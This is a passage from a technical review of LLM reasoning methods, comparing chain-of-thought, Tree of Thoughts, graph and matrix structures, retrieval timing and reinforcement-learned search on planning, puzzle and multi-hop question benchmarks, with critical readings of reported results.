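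The model also has to be capable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0 to 89.5 percent and GPT-4o from 42.8 to 64.2, but the smaller Gemma 2 showed no improvement on Blocksworld. Most of Gemini's remaining errors were wrong plans that it accepted. On a separate test set with up to seven blocks, it scored 79.5 percent when it checked its own plans and 92.7 percent when VAL checked them, so a program was still clearly better at checking longer plans.

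### Tree of Thoughts against 150 guesses

Stechly and colleagues also compared repeated guessing with Tree of Thoughts (ToT). From published prices, they estimated that one ToT search on the Game of 24 costs as much as about 150 chain-of-thought attempts. They then asked GPT-4 for up to 150 direct answers per puzzle and used a program to pick out a correct one. This solved 70 percent of the 100 puzzles, compared with 74 percent for ToT on the same set.

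Four puzzles out of 100 could easily be due to chance. Direct answers are also shorter than chains, so the 150 guesses probably cost less than the tree. The result weakens the main argument for ToT at equal cost, that plain sampling levels off. In the two earlier experiments, 100 chains with a perfect checker solved only 49 and 56 percent.

The comparison is inconclusive because Stechly and colleagues ran only their own baseline and took ToT's score from the original paper. Their baseline solved 42 percent of the puzzles with 25 direct answers per puzzle, while Yao and colleagues' baseline had solved 33 percent with 100. A different version of GPT-4, a different prompt or different sampling settings could explain the gap, and any of these might have changed ToT's score too.

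Stechly and colleagues argue that ToT succeeds because a classical breadth-first search keeps track of the alternatives and combines the steps, so the model only has to propose and rate single steps. They add that such techniques "do not scale beyond the simplest toy instances".

The explanation is incomplete, because when Wang, Jain and colleagues replaced the search's ratings with random choices, it solved no puzzles. The algorithm helps only if the model's ratings carry some information. Stechly and colleagues didn't run ToT on larger problems, so the claim about scaling needs evidence from other studies.

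### Why smaller steps are easier

Researchers have proposed two theories of when it helps to divide a problem into steps. In *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measure how much a model would have to memorise. Suppose a word problem has four quantities, each with 100 possible values. A table that gives the answer directly needs 100⁴ entries, or 100 million. If the problem is solved in three steps that each combine two quantities, three tables of 100² entries are enough, or 30,000 entries in total. GSM8K problems are about this size, with an average of 3.9 quantities and 3.2 steps.

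Kang and colleagues treat the count as a guide to how many examples a model needs to learn a task, though a language model doesn't literally fill in tables.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat each answer as a choice among m options. They derive a power law for the probability of error:

error ≈ c × m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

Here D is the number of training examples, c is a constant, and d is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the inputs vary. More options make the task harder for two reasons. The same data has to cover more answers, so the nearest example with the right answer is farther away. The regions for different answers are also closer together, so the model's prediction has to change more abruptly between them. Each effect contributes a factor of m^(1/d).

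In a chain, each step is a smaller choice, and the errors of the steps add up:

error of the chain ≈ c × D^(−1/d) × (m₁^(2/d) + … + mₙ^(2/d))

When d = 2, the exponent 2/d equals 1, so each step's error is proportional to its number of options. Leaving out the shared factor, choosing among 64 answers gives an error of 64 in a single step, 8 + 8 = 16 in two equal steps, and 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 in three. Two unequal steps with 32 and 2 options give 32 + 2 = 34, so equal steps are better. The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), which is about 3 for d = 2 and about 20 for d = 6.

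Splitting a choice that is already small into steps increases the error. With d = 6, choosing directly among 64 answers gives an error of 4.0, while choosing in three steps gives 4.8. Nadgir and colleagues use this to explain why longer reasoning sometimes hurts. When they varied how long Qwen2.5-7B reasoned about mathematics problems, its error was lowest at an intermediate length. They acknowledge that such experiments don't prove that a best length exists.

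The formulas are upper limits on the error, so comparing them assumes that real errors follow the limits. The theory also assumes that the model can identify the plausible next steps, and it leaves out backtracking, because any wrong step counts as a failure. Its "tree" is the set of all chains a model could write, not the search in Tree of Thoughts. The theory can help somewhat in designing a thought, but not in choosing how many branches to keep.

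### Six tasks, from school mathematics to Blocksworld

Kang and colleagues tested their account on two OpenAI models from 2023. The table gives GPT-4's results as percentages. MusiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. In the list problem, the model must choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are adjacent. In the flight problem, it must find a route between two mid-sized cities.

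| GPT-4 | Direct | CoT | Voting over chains | ToT | ToT with smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.2 | 94.1 | – | 96.0 | – |
| MusiQue | 62.5 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.4 | – |
| List problem | 42.0 | 75.1 | – | – | – |
| Flight routes | – | 70.5 | 71.1 | 79.5 | – |
| Game of 24 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 58 | 86 |
| Blocksworld, 2 actions | 53.3 | 58.9 | 66.2 | 51.1 | 93.3 |
| Blocksworld, 4 actions | 35.7 | 36.7 | 36.9 | 26.2 | 72.6 |
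| Blocksworld, 6 actions | 40.1 | 42.0 | 45.4 | 11.7 | 49.3 |

Writing out steps helps most when the steps show every value they use. On the list problem, CoT scored 75.1 percent when the worked examples stated every intermediate value and 48.6 percent when they left some out.

ToT's tree search added little on school mathematics, where the next step is usually clear. Kang and colleagues examined 50 GSM8K problems and found that 49 can be solved by repeatedly finding an equation with one unknown and solving it. With the same number of tokens, voting over chains of thought beat ToT on this set.

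Flight routes are different because a model that names the next city directly must have learned the right connection for every pair of current city and destination. For 154 cities, that is 154², or almost 24,000 cases. With ToT, the model only has to list the cities with direct flights from the current one, and the search program assembles the route.

The model can also run that search itself. GPT-3.5 solved 53.3 percent of these routes with CoT, 75.4 percent with ToT, and 73.0 percent when it wrote out the entire breadth-first search as a single chain. GPT-4 solved only 68.9 percent in a single chain, compared with 79.5 percent with the external search.

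On Blocksworld, plain ToT did worse than direct prompting. GPT-4 often proposed illegal moves, and one illegal move invalidates every branch below it. In the improved version, GPT-4 had to explain why an action was allowed before proposing it, for example that the hand is holding the block and nothing is on top of the target. Almost all its proposals were then legal. A similar remedy made self-critique work for Gemini.

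Plain ToT and CoT don't always rank in the same order, however. In *PlanU* (2025), ToT beat CoT with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on a version of Blocksworld in which 20 percent of actions fail at random.

For the Game of 24, the improved version split each move in two. GPT-4 first chose one of the 6 pairs of numbers and then one of the 6 operations, instead of choosing among all 36 moves at once. Under the power law with d = 2, this reduces the error from 36 to 12. The score rose from 58 to 86 percent, but smaller steps don't explain the whole gain, because GPT-4 also had help combining the three equations into a final expression. Mistakes in combining them fell from 10.0 to 1.6 percent.

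The gain also depended heavily on the number of worked examples in the prompt. The improved version solved 86 percent of the puzzles with five examples but only 23 percent with three.

Kang and colleagues conclude that a tree helps when the next step is hard to compute, and that voting over chains is better otherwise. The results mostly support this, but Blocksworld is an awkward example of a hard problem. Finding the shortest plan is hard, as they point out, but it is easy to find some plan by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. A model that knows this method needs no search if longer plans are acceptable.

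### Pruning repeated states

Because moves in Blocksworld are reversible, a search keeps returning to arrangements it has already seen. Kang and colleagues count at most K! × 2^(K−1) arrangements of K blocks, or 192 for four blocks. Including those with a block in the hand raises the number to 288. A tree with two actions per state and a depth of eight actions contains 510 states, so with four blocks it must contain repeats.

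*Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (Hamm and Ajanovic, 2026) adapts a pruning method from classical planning. A state's novelty is the size of the smallest set of facts that are true in it and have never been true together before. If B is on C for the first time in the search, the state's novelty is 1. If every fact has been true before but two are true together for the first time, the novelty is 2. The planner discards states whose novelty exceeds a chosen limit. In the Game of 24, this could remove an average of 88 percent of all states without losing the solution.

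Their version of ToT asks the model for an action, the resulting state, and whether that state meets the goal. It then shows the model a list of earlier states and asks whether the new one is novel. If the answer is no, the program prunes the branch.

The experiments used Qwen3 14B, with its reasoning mode on and off, on sets of 50 problems each. Logistics is a planning task about delivering packages by truck and plane, and the MATH problems come from the hardest level of that dataset. The table shows results for depth-first search, with average tokens per problem.

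| Qwen3 14B | Plain ToT, solved | Tokens | With pruning, solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, reasoning off | 7 | 231,000 | 5 | 146,000 |
| Blocksworld, reasoning on | 47 | 330,000 | 42 | 18,000 |
| Logistics, reasoning off | 24 | 101,000 | 19 | 12,000 |
| Logistics, reasoning on | 47 | 69,000 | 48 | 9,000 |
| MATH, reasoning off | 9 | 55,000 | 8 | 128,000 |
| MATH, reasoning on | 38 | 9,000 | 42 | 10,000 |

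Pruning cut the cost of a working search by a factor of 18 on Blocksworld and almost 8 on Logistics. Hamm and Ajanovic report a saving of up to 20 times at the same performance, which is slightly generous, since the pruned search solved five fewer Blocksworld problems. On MATH, the extra questions about novelty cancelled out the savings from pruning. Their breadth-first scores for plain ToT are identical on Blocksworld and MATH, probably because of a copying error.

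With reasoning on, Qwen answered correctly in all 50 ordinary tests, but most of these involved exact repeats. In a harder test with no repeats, it recognised at most one of the 50 states that a classical planner would have pruned, so it wasn't really measuring novelty. If the states have a fixed written form, an ordinary program can detect exact repeats with very little compute. The model's judgement is worth the extra compute only when the same state can appear in different words.

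The comparison with simpler methods is less complete. When asked directly for a plan, Qwen solved 3 of 50 Blocksworld problems with reasoning off and 23 with it on. Plain ToT solved 47, but Hamm and Ajanovic tested it only on problems with plans of eight actions or fewer, and they don't say whether the direct test had the same limit. They also didn't give Qwen several direct attempts with a program to check them. If all problems were equally hard, three attempts with a 46 percent chance of success each would solve 84 percent of them. Among stronger models, GPT-4o solved 6 of 10 problems directly, and the reasoning model GPT-5 solved all 10.

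### What limits the search on longer plans

The Blocksworld experiments support the claim that ToT scales badly, at least in the forms researchers have tested. Kang and colleagues' improved tree beat voting over 100 chains by 36 points on four-action plans but by only 4 points on six-action plans. Hamm and Ajanovic stopped at eight actions because deeper searches required too many resources. With two branches per state, extending the tree from 8 to 16 actions raises the number of states from 510 to 131,070.

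But repeated guessing also scales poorly, because the chance that a whole plan is correct shrinks with every added action. ToT needs a lot of compute because it calls a model to generate and rate states, not because it uses breadth-first search, and each call can return a wrong answer. Classical planners search far larger trees on a single processor core because they generate and rate states with ordinary code.

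*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) still uses a language model but removes most of these model calls. The model writes a program that rates states, and a classical search uses that program. This combination solved harder problems than programs that choose each action directly. The result supports using a classical algorithm for the search, as long as code also rates the states.

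A validator such as VAL can't replace those ratings, because it can confirm that every action in an unfinished plan is legal but not that the plan is getting closer to the goal. It does prevent the errors that come from a model judging its own finished plans. GPT-4's success rate on Blocksworld rose from 55 to 87 percent when a program, rather than GPT-4 itself, critiqued its plans. The remaining errors come mainly from the model that generates the plans. On a hard version of Logistics, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 38.8 percent even with VAL's feedback, compared with 32.8 percent when it judged itself.

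Illegal moves also come from the generator, though a tree makes them worse by building on them. Before Hamm and Ajanovic added an explanation of the difference between picking up and unstacking, their plain ToT solved no Blocksworld problems. The repeated states and the growth with depth come from the tree itself.

The strongest models now plan well without external tree search. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with one attempt at each and no tools, the best classical planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

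On Blocksworld, Gemini often used the simple strategy of first putting every block on the table. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini still solved 231 tasks, while GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152. These models need far more computing power than the planners, which often finish within seconds.

Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues relied on VAL to identify the invalid plans. External planners still help some current models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests a system that has the model write the problem in a formal planning language. With this system, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four planning sets and more than 90 percent of the fourth, far more than it solved alone. GPT-5 mini's average rose from 76.6 to 91.6 percent. Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing, because it already solved about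 97 percent without the system.

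## Questions that need facts from several documents

A multi-hop question is hard because its answer depends on facts from two or more sources, whereas a Blocksworld problem statement contains every fact the solver needs. One HotpotQA question asks for a screenwriter of *Evolution* who also co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. The answer is David Weissman. One source gives his credit on *Evolution*, and another credits him as a writer of *The Family Man* and lists Cage and Leoni in its cast.

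A thought structure can help a model combine facts from several documents, but not if the search misses one of them or the model overlooks one in its prompt. In recent experiments, these failures reduced accuracy more than the choice between a chain, a tree and a graph did.

### One question as a chain, a tree and a graph

A chain can answer the Weissman question in one call. The model might name the film, list its writers, and check which of them worked on *Evolution*. Each step can use all the text before it, so the model has both facts when it reaches its conclusion.

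A tree search has no operation that joins separate branches. If one branch starts from *Evolution* and another from the Cage film, neither contains both facts. One branch has to collect both by itself, as a chain does.

In a graph, a thought can have two parents. Huang (2026) proposed a graph method called Network-of-Thought in *Reasoning Topology Matters*. The method broke this question into six thoughts. Two cover Weissman and his credit on *Evolution*, two cover *The Family Man* and its writer, the fifth combines the two pairs, and the sixth gives the answer.

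The method works as follows.

1. One call turns the question into a graph of facts, subgoals and a conclusion, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The program caps these values at 0.5, because the model tended to start out nearly certain of everything.
2. The program scores every unresolved thought and picks the one with the highest score.
3. Another call expands that thought. It can add thoughts and links, and it can change the confidence.
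4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until its confidence in the conclusion reaches 0.8, the values stop changing, or it has made 20 expansions.
5. The program traces a path from the conclusion back to the facts, and a last call writes the answer.

The score in step 2 is a weighted sum:

score = 0.4 × uncertainty + 0.4 × dependency + 0.2 × conflict

Uncertainty is 1 minus the confidence. Dependency is the share of later thoughts that depend on this one, and conflict is 1 if a link marks a contradiction and 0 otherwise. On HotpotQA, picking thoughts at random worked as well as using this formula.

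All three methods got the Weissman question right. In the graph, the first thought names David Weissman, so the model had apparently connected the two sources before the program merged anything.

### Network-of-Thought under a single scoring rule

Huang tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and two open models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The four benchmarks were GSM8K, the Game of 24, HotpotQA and ProofWriter. ProofWriter is a set of logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by strict string match, which compares the answer with the reference or, in the Game of 24, evaluates the expression.

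| Model and benchmark | Chain-of-thought | Tree of Thoughts | Network-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | **89.5** | 69.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Game of 24 | 58.0 | 11.0 | **75.0** |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | **86.3** | 72.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ProofWriter | 43.3 | **51.7** | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GSM8K | 91.0 | 76.5 | **91.5** |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Game of 24 | 48.0 | 59.0 | **61.0** |
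| Llama-3.3-70B, HotpotQA | 68.0 | 73.0 | **73.3** |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ProofWriter | **79.7** | 61.7 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 82.0 | 63.5 | **91.5** |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Game of 24 | **48.0** | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, HotpotQA | 72.3 | 73.7 | **77.3** |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ProofWriter | **76.3** | 70.7 | 65.0 |

Huang's main results don't score every method by this rule. They give string-match scores for CoT and ToT, and for the graph they add the verdict of a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which accepts any answer that means the same as the reference. On HotpotQA the judge raised the graph's score by 14 to 18 points, depending on the model. A reader who compares the graph's 91.0 percent with CoT's 86.3 would conclude that the graph won. But Huang also had the judge score the other two methods with GPT-4o-mini:

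| GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA | Calls per question | Tokens per question | String match | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | 1,537 | 86.3% | 95.7% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 29 | 44,298 | 72.3% | 88.0% |
| Network-of-Thought | about 12 | 15,254 | 73.3% | 91.0% |

CoT did best under both rules and used a tenth of the graph's tokens. The graph beat the tree 91.0 to 88.0, a difference of nine questions out of 300. Huang estimates that the experiment can detect differences of about five points, and a second run of the graph method with the same default weights scored 88.0, the same as the tree. CoT had a higher judge score than the graph with GPT-4o-mini, although the paper states that the graph scored highest with all three models. For the two open models, the paper gives a judge score only for the graph.

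Some leniency makes sense on HotpotQA, because string match can reject a correct answer when its wording differs or the reference is incomplete. For example, David Diamond co-wrote both films with Weissman, but the answer key lists only Weissman. But the judge seems to have been too lenient. In the Game of 24, it accepted 86 percent of the graph's answers, while the exact check accepted 75 percent. A few of the extra answers may have been correct expressions in an unusual format, but Huang's appendix also lists (8 × 2) + (13 − 9), which equals 20, as correct.

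The ToT baseline was weak too. It solved 11 percent of the Game of 24 puzzles with GPT-4o-mini, while ToT solved 56 percent in *MDToC* with the same model. The results therefore give little evidence of how a well-designed tree would compare with a graph.

The tree's 29 calls on HotpotQA used 29 times as many tokens as the single CoT call, so each call evidently included all the source passages. Huang's prompts instruct the model to take its facts from these passages. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can combine facts it is given, and a single chain did this well.

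### Matrix of Thought and its fact correction

Matrix of Thought, the method that Tang and Wu compared with RATT, searches a knowledge graph for facts. Before it answers any questions, a model reads the whole document collection and extracts triples, each made of two entities and the relation between them, such as (David Weissman, co-wrote, *The Family Man*). The program merges duplicates and links the triples into the graph. A search then returns matching triples with the passages they came from, a combination Tang and Wu call a knowledge unit.

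The standard matrix has three rows and four columns. The model fills one column at a time, and for each new thought it is shown part of the one above. When a column is complete, the program searches again with the question and all three thoughts. A model call uses the results to correct factual errors and merge the thoughts into one text, which starts the next column.

Tang and Wu scored answers by exact match and by F1, which here measures overlapping words. If the reference is "David Weissman" and the answer is "screenwriter David Weissman", two of the answer's three words are right and both reference words are present, so

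F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

Exact match would give this answer zero. The table shows the average F1 as a percentage.

| Method (GPT-4o-mini) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Chain-of-thought, no examples | 35.5 | 32.4 |
| Chain-of-thought, with examples | 37.6 | 36.3 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 36.8 | 34.5 |
| Plain RAG | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| RAT | 39.2 | 37.6 |
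| RATT | 41.0 | 40.6 |
| Matrix of Thought | **45.2** | **45.4** |

Matrix of Thought scored 7.6 and 9.1 points higher than CoT with examples. Without documents, the model had to rely on its memory, and Matrix of Thought's HotpotQA score fell to 38.4, almost the same as direct prompting, even with twelve thoughts in the matrix.

In Tang and Wu's ablations on HotpotQA, removing the documents lowered F1 by 6.8 points, and removing the link between successive thoughts lowered it by 4.3. The two losses were about equal by exact match, so neither part clearly matters more on this dataset. Tang and Wu nevertheless conclude that the thought structure matters more than the retrieved knowledge.

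The form of the documents also mattered. The method scored 40.7 with passages but no triples, and 42.3 with triples but no passages. This makes sense for multi-hop questions, because a triple states which entity connects two documents. However, building the knowledge graph takes extra model calls, and Tang and Wu compared running times only with RATT, not with CoT, ToT or plain RAG.

### Finding the facts and using them

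A wrong answer in Tang and Wu's test could come from a bad search or from a model that misused good passages. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, DeR2, designed to distinguish these failures. DeR2 gives a model the same question several times and changes only the accompanying material.

The questions come from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. Doctoral students wrote each question and its answer, and listed the theorems, formulas and other concepts needed to solve it. They then collected documents that explain these concepts, along with distractors that are on the same topic but don't help. Each question has 6.5 documents on average. The team kept a question only if a model failed it three times without the concepts and solved it at least once with them.

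They tested 14 models, mostly from 2025, and averaged two runs:

| The model receives the question and | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| the list of needed concepts | 75.4% |
| only the relevant documents | 62.9% |
| the relevant documents and the distractors | 51.2% |
| nothing else | 55.9% |

Even with a list of exactly the right concepts, models got a quarter of the questions wrong, so some of the difficulty is in the reasoning. Accuracy fell another 12.5 points when models had to extract the concepts from documents. Adding distractors lowered it by 11.7 more, the only one of these losses that a perfect search would prevent.

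Twelve of the 14 models scored lower on average with the full set of documents than with none. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 64.2 to 53.7 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 49.3 to 40.0. The exceptions were GPT-5.2, which rose from 65.8 to 71.1, and Gemini 3 Flash, which rose from 60.5 to 66.0. Some newer models may therefore be better at ignoring irrelevant text.

Ying and colleagues attribute the drop to a failed switch in how models reason. Given documents, models "often abandon a viable parametric reasoning path", meaning a line of reasoning from what they learned in training, and then fail to build a sound argument from the documents to replace it. In a second type of error, a model names the right concept but uses a familiar method instead of the procedure the concept describes.

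To see where the reasoning went wrong, the researchers had another model list the concepts that five of the tested models used. The models used 28 percent of the required concepts whether they had no documents, the relevant documents, or the full set. When given the list of concepts, they used 69 percent. By this measure, the models learned almost nothing new from the documents, so the documents mostly affected how they reasoned. That fits the explanation that models abandon a line of reasoning, but it doesn't explain why the relevant documents raised accuracy by seven points. The labelling model may have missed some concepts.

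Part of the loss from distractors could also come from the test's setup. To keep inputs short enough for every model, the program cut the middle out of texts longer than 30,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 words. Many theoretical papers are longer than that. The published description is unclear on whether the limit applied to each document or to all of them together. If it applied to all of them together, each distractor would also push relevant text out of the prompt.

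### Looking something up after a long chain

A model can also lose track of a fact while it reasons. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, gave five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a list of keys and values that was between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens long. In one version, the prompt named the key and the model had to return its value. In the other, the key was the answer to a mathematics problem, so the model had to solve the problem before it could look up the value.

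All five models were much less accurate when they had to reason first, even though they usually solved the mathematics problem. Whitecross and Rahimi call this effect "lost in thought". To find the cause, they inserted the correct key and the opening of the matching entry into the model's output. The models still often made up the value instead of copying it, perhaps because their own reasoning had added similar text that interfered.

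Whitecross and Rahimi address this by making lookup a separate action. The model writes a marker that opens a recall passage. Until it closes the passage, the program allows only tokens that continue an exact copy of some stretch of the prompt or the model's earlier output. The model chooses what to copy but cannot change the wording. The researchers trained models to use this action by rewarding right answers and recall of the right passages.

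In the version that required reasoning first, the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from 23.0 to 97.6 percent with short contexts and from 7.5 to 86.3 percent with long ones. But looking up a value in a list is an unusually strict test, because one wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

Results were different on multi-hop questions. On a mix of HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, the trained model, which had to copy recalled passages exactly, scored 62.2. A version with the same training that could reword them scored 70.2, and a version that got no reward for recalling the right passages scored 54.8. Rewarding correct recall therefore helped, but requiring exact copying lowered the score by eight points. The experiments covered only small models, and larger ones may lose less accuracy as they reason.

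### Searching only when the model is unsure

If irrelevant text does harm, a method should search less often and choose its moments. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, tested this on reasoning models, whose chains run to thousands of tokens. Their program splits the chain into steps as the model writes it, and after each step estimates how much the model needs outside facts:

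uncertainty = 0.40 × doubt + 0.35 × coverage + 0.25 × disagreement

Doubt is measured by asking the model how confident it is in its current conclusion. Coverage is high when the people, places or works in the step are rare or ambiguous in the document collection. Disagreement is measured by comparing three alternative continuations of the same step. A small trained network takes the score, the text so far and the record of earlier searches as input, and decides whether to search. It was trained with a reward equal to the answer's F1 minus a penalty for each search and for the delay.

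One example question asks for the director of the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall fell. The model recalled the year, 1989, with little doubt, and the program did not search for it. The program searched once to check the film, *Driving Miss Daisy*, and again for the director. IRCoT, which searches after every sentence, searched four times for the same question, including for some facts the model already knew.

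The main test used MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four facts, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1.

| Method | Searches per question | F1 | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | 48.7 | 12.4 |
| One search before reasoning | 1.0 | 59.4 | 13.2 |
| A search at every reasoning step | 4.2 | about 62.6 | 21.2 |
| IRCoT, a search after every sentence | 3.4 | 65.4 | 18.7 |
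| Searches at random moments | 1.8 | 62.7 | – |
| Searches when uncertain | 1.8 | **71.2** | 14.1 |

Guo and colleagues don't list an F1 score for searching at every step, but they report 14.9 points per search over 4.2 searches, which works out to about 62.6. Searching 1.8 times at random moments gave the same score, so more than doubling the number of searches added nothing. Choosing the right moments to search added 8.5 points. The uncertainty method's lead over IRCoT also grew with the number of facts a question needed, from 3.2 points for two facts to 8.4 for four.

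The comparison isn't entirely even, because the uncertainty method learned from about 20,000 training questions, while IRCoT needs only a prompt. A version of the method trained on HotpotQA still scored 68.9 on MuSiQue, so familiarity with the benchmark explains little of the lead. Search-R1, a model trained to decide when to search, scored 66.8 with 2.4 searches. Despite its name, the every-step baseline may not search at every step, since it made only 4.2 searches and chains on MuSiQue averaged 8.7 steps in a separate check.

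Poorly timed searches remained a problem even for the uncertainty method. Guo and colleagues sorted 847 of its failures by cause. In 43 percent, the document collection lacked the needed fact, and in 26 percent, the query was bad. In the other 31 percent, a search interrupted the model while it was still exploring approaches and committed it too early to one of them. Ying and colleagues saw something similar on DeR2, in a different kind of task.

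These results also raise doubts about Tang and Wu's baselines. In Guo and colleagues' test, one search before reasoning raised F1 on HotpotQA from 51.2 to 62.8. In Tang and Wu's test, plain RAG gained only 0.7 points over direct prompting. The models and document collections differ, but a gap this large suggests that their plain RAG had poor retrieval, which would make every structure built on better retrieval look stronger.

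### Retrieving worked reasoning instead of facts

What the library contains can matter as much as when the system searches it. Arabzadeh and colleagues, whose tests with code from GitHub gave mixed results, also built a library of thinking traces, the long chains of thought that a reasoning model writes while solving a problem. The library held traces by an older Google model, Gemini 2 Thinking, for about 59,000 problems, most of them mathematical. For a new problem, the system searched once, before the model started to reason, and added the three best matches to the prompt.

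Their main benchmark was AIME 2025–2026, a set of 60 competition mathematics problems. Each problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so these are not multi-document questions. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Added to the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Final solutions without the reasoning | 81.7 | 83.3 | 68.3 |
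| Complete traces | 86.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Excerpts of 512 tokens from traces | 91.7 | **85.0** | 80.0 |
| Traces rewritten as advice on likely mistakes | **93.3** | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| Traces reduced to their central idea | 88.3 | 83.3 | **83.3** |

GPT-5's score rose from 86.7 to 91.7 percent, a gain of three problems out of 60 that could easily be chance, and it reached the same 91.7 percent with the GitHub library. The evidence is stronger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 16 more problems with excerpts and 18 more with central ideas, but only four more with GitHub code.

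Part of Gemini's gain may come from finishing its answers rather than from better reasoning. Arabzadeh and colleagues limited each answer to 16,000 tokens, and in their worked example, all eight of Gemini's attempts without retrieval stopped mid-sentence. A hint that shortens the search for an approach could help a model finish within the limit, but a higher limit might have helped as much.

The gains were smaller on other subjects. On 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-5's score rose from 83.8 percent to 84.8 percent with excerpts and to 87.4 percent with traces rewritten as short procedures. The quality of the traces also mattered. When the open model QwQ-32B solved the same 59,000 problems, excerpts from its traces left GPT-5's AIME score at 86.7.

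With the best rewritten version for each benchmark, the method lowered GPT-5's average cost from 1.22 to 1.04 cents per question, because the model wrote less and output tokens cost more than input tokens. But picking the best of several versions after seeing the test scores makes both the accuracy and the cost look better than they are.

On multi-hop questions, short excerpts from traces helped all three models, while the complete traces left GPT-5's score unchanged and lowered GPT-OSS's by five points. Models also did better on DeR2 when given a short list of concepts than when given the documents that contained them.

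### What this means for searching at every step

RAT searches once for every step of its draft, whether or not the step needs it. When this helps can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose a drafted step is wrong with probability w. A search leads the model to fix a wrong step with probability f, and to spoil a correct one with probability b. Then searching improves the step on average if

w × f > (1 − w) × b

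For example, if f = 0.5 and b = 0.05, searching on a step that is wrong 40 percent of the time fixes 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of drafts and spoils 0.6 × 0.05 = 3 percent. On a step that is wrong 5 percent of the time, it fixes 2.5 percent and spoils 4.75 percent, so the model would do better without the search. The break-even error rate is w = 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 percent.

This would explain why RAT did so well in Minecraft, where models often get the recipes wrong, and why it gained little on HotpotQA, where it scored 1.2 F1 points above direct prompting in Tang and Wu's test. Some steps in a multi-hop question concern well-known facts, such as the year the Berlin Wall fell, and searching for these mostly adds risk and delay. RAT's instruction to leave correct text unchanged should keep b low, but the DeR2 results suggest that irrelevant documents often sway models.

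The "lost in thought" effect should be weaker in RAT than in a single long chain, because each revision is a new call and the model doesn't have to reason for thousands of tokens between reading a fact and using it. This is a prediction, since Whitecross and Rahimi didn't test RAT.

A version of RAT that kept the draft and revisions but searched only for steps where the model expressed doubt would skip some of the searches it most needed, because a model can be confidently wrong. ChatGPT's plan for the golden apple had the player combine an apple with a bucket of water, with no sign of doubt. RAT would at least look up the recipe. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the model's stated confidence ranked a sound step above a faulty one 83 percent of the time, so a program that relied on it alone would leave some faulty steps unchecked.

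## Reasoning models that search within a single chain

A reasoning model can try an approach, test the result, and switch to another approach if the test fails, all within one long reply and without an outside program. Tree of Thoughts uses a program and many separate model calls to do this. If training can build the same behaviour into the model, the external tree search may be unnecessary.

### How training produces the search

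Developers teach this behaviour by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the rewarded attempts more probable. The problems must have answers that a program can check, such as a number or code that passes tests. A common procedure, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares k attempts at the same problem. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's average:

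Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

Suppose two of eight chains reach the right answer and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each right chain has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the text in the two right chains more likely and the text in the other six less likely.

The reward depends only on the final answer, yet it also encourages checking. Suppose a model's first approach works 30 percent of the time. If the model notices half of its failures, never rejects a right answer, and then tries a second approach with the same odds, its success rate is

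0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.405

Chains that include a check and a second try therefore earn the reward more often, so training makes them more common without anyone having to write a rule for when to backtrack.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* explains how this differs from a search at the time of use. In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the model's parameters, so the model keeps what it learned for later problems. A tree search uses ratings to guide the search on one problem without changing the model. Developers can also combine the two by training a model on the successful lines of reasoning that a tree search finds.

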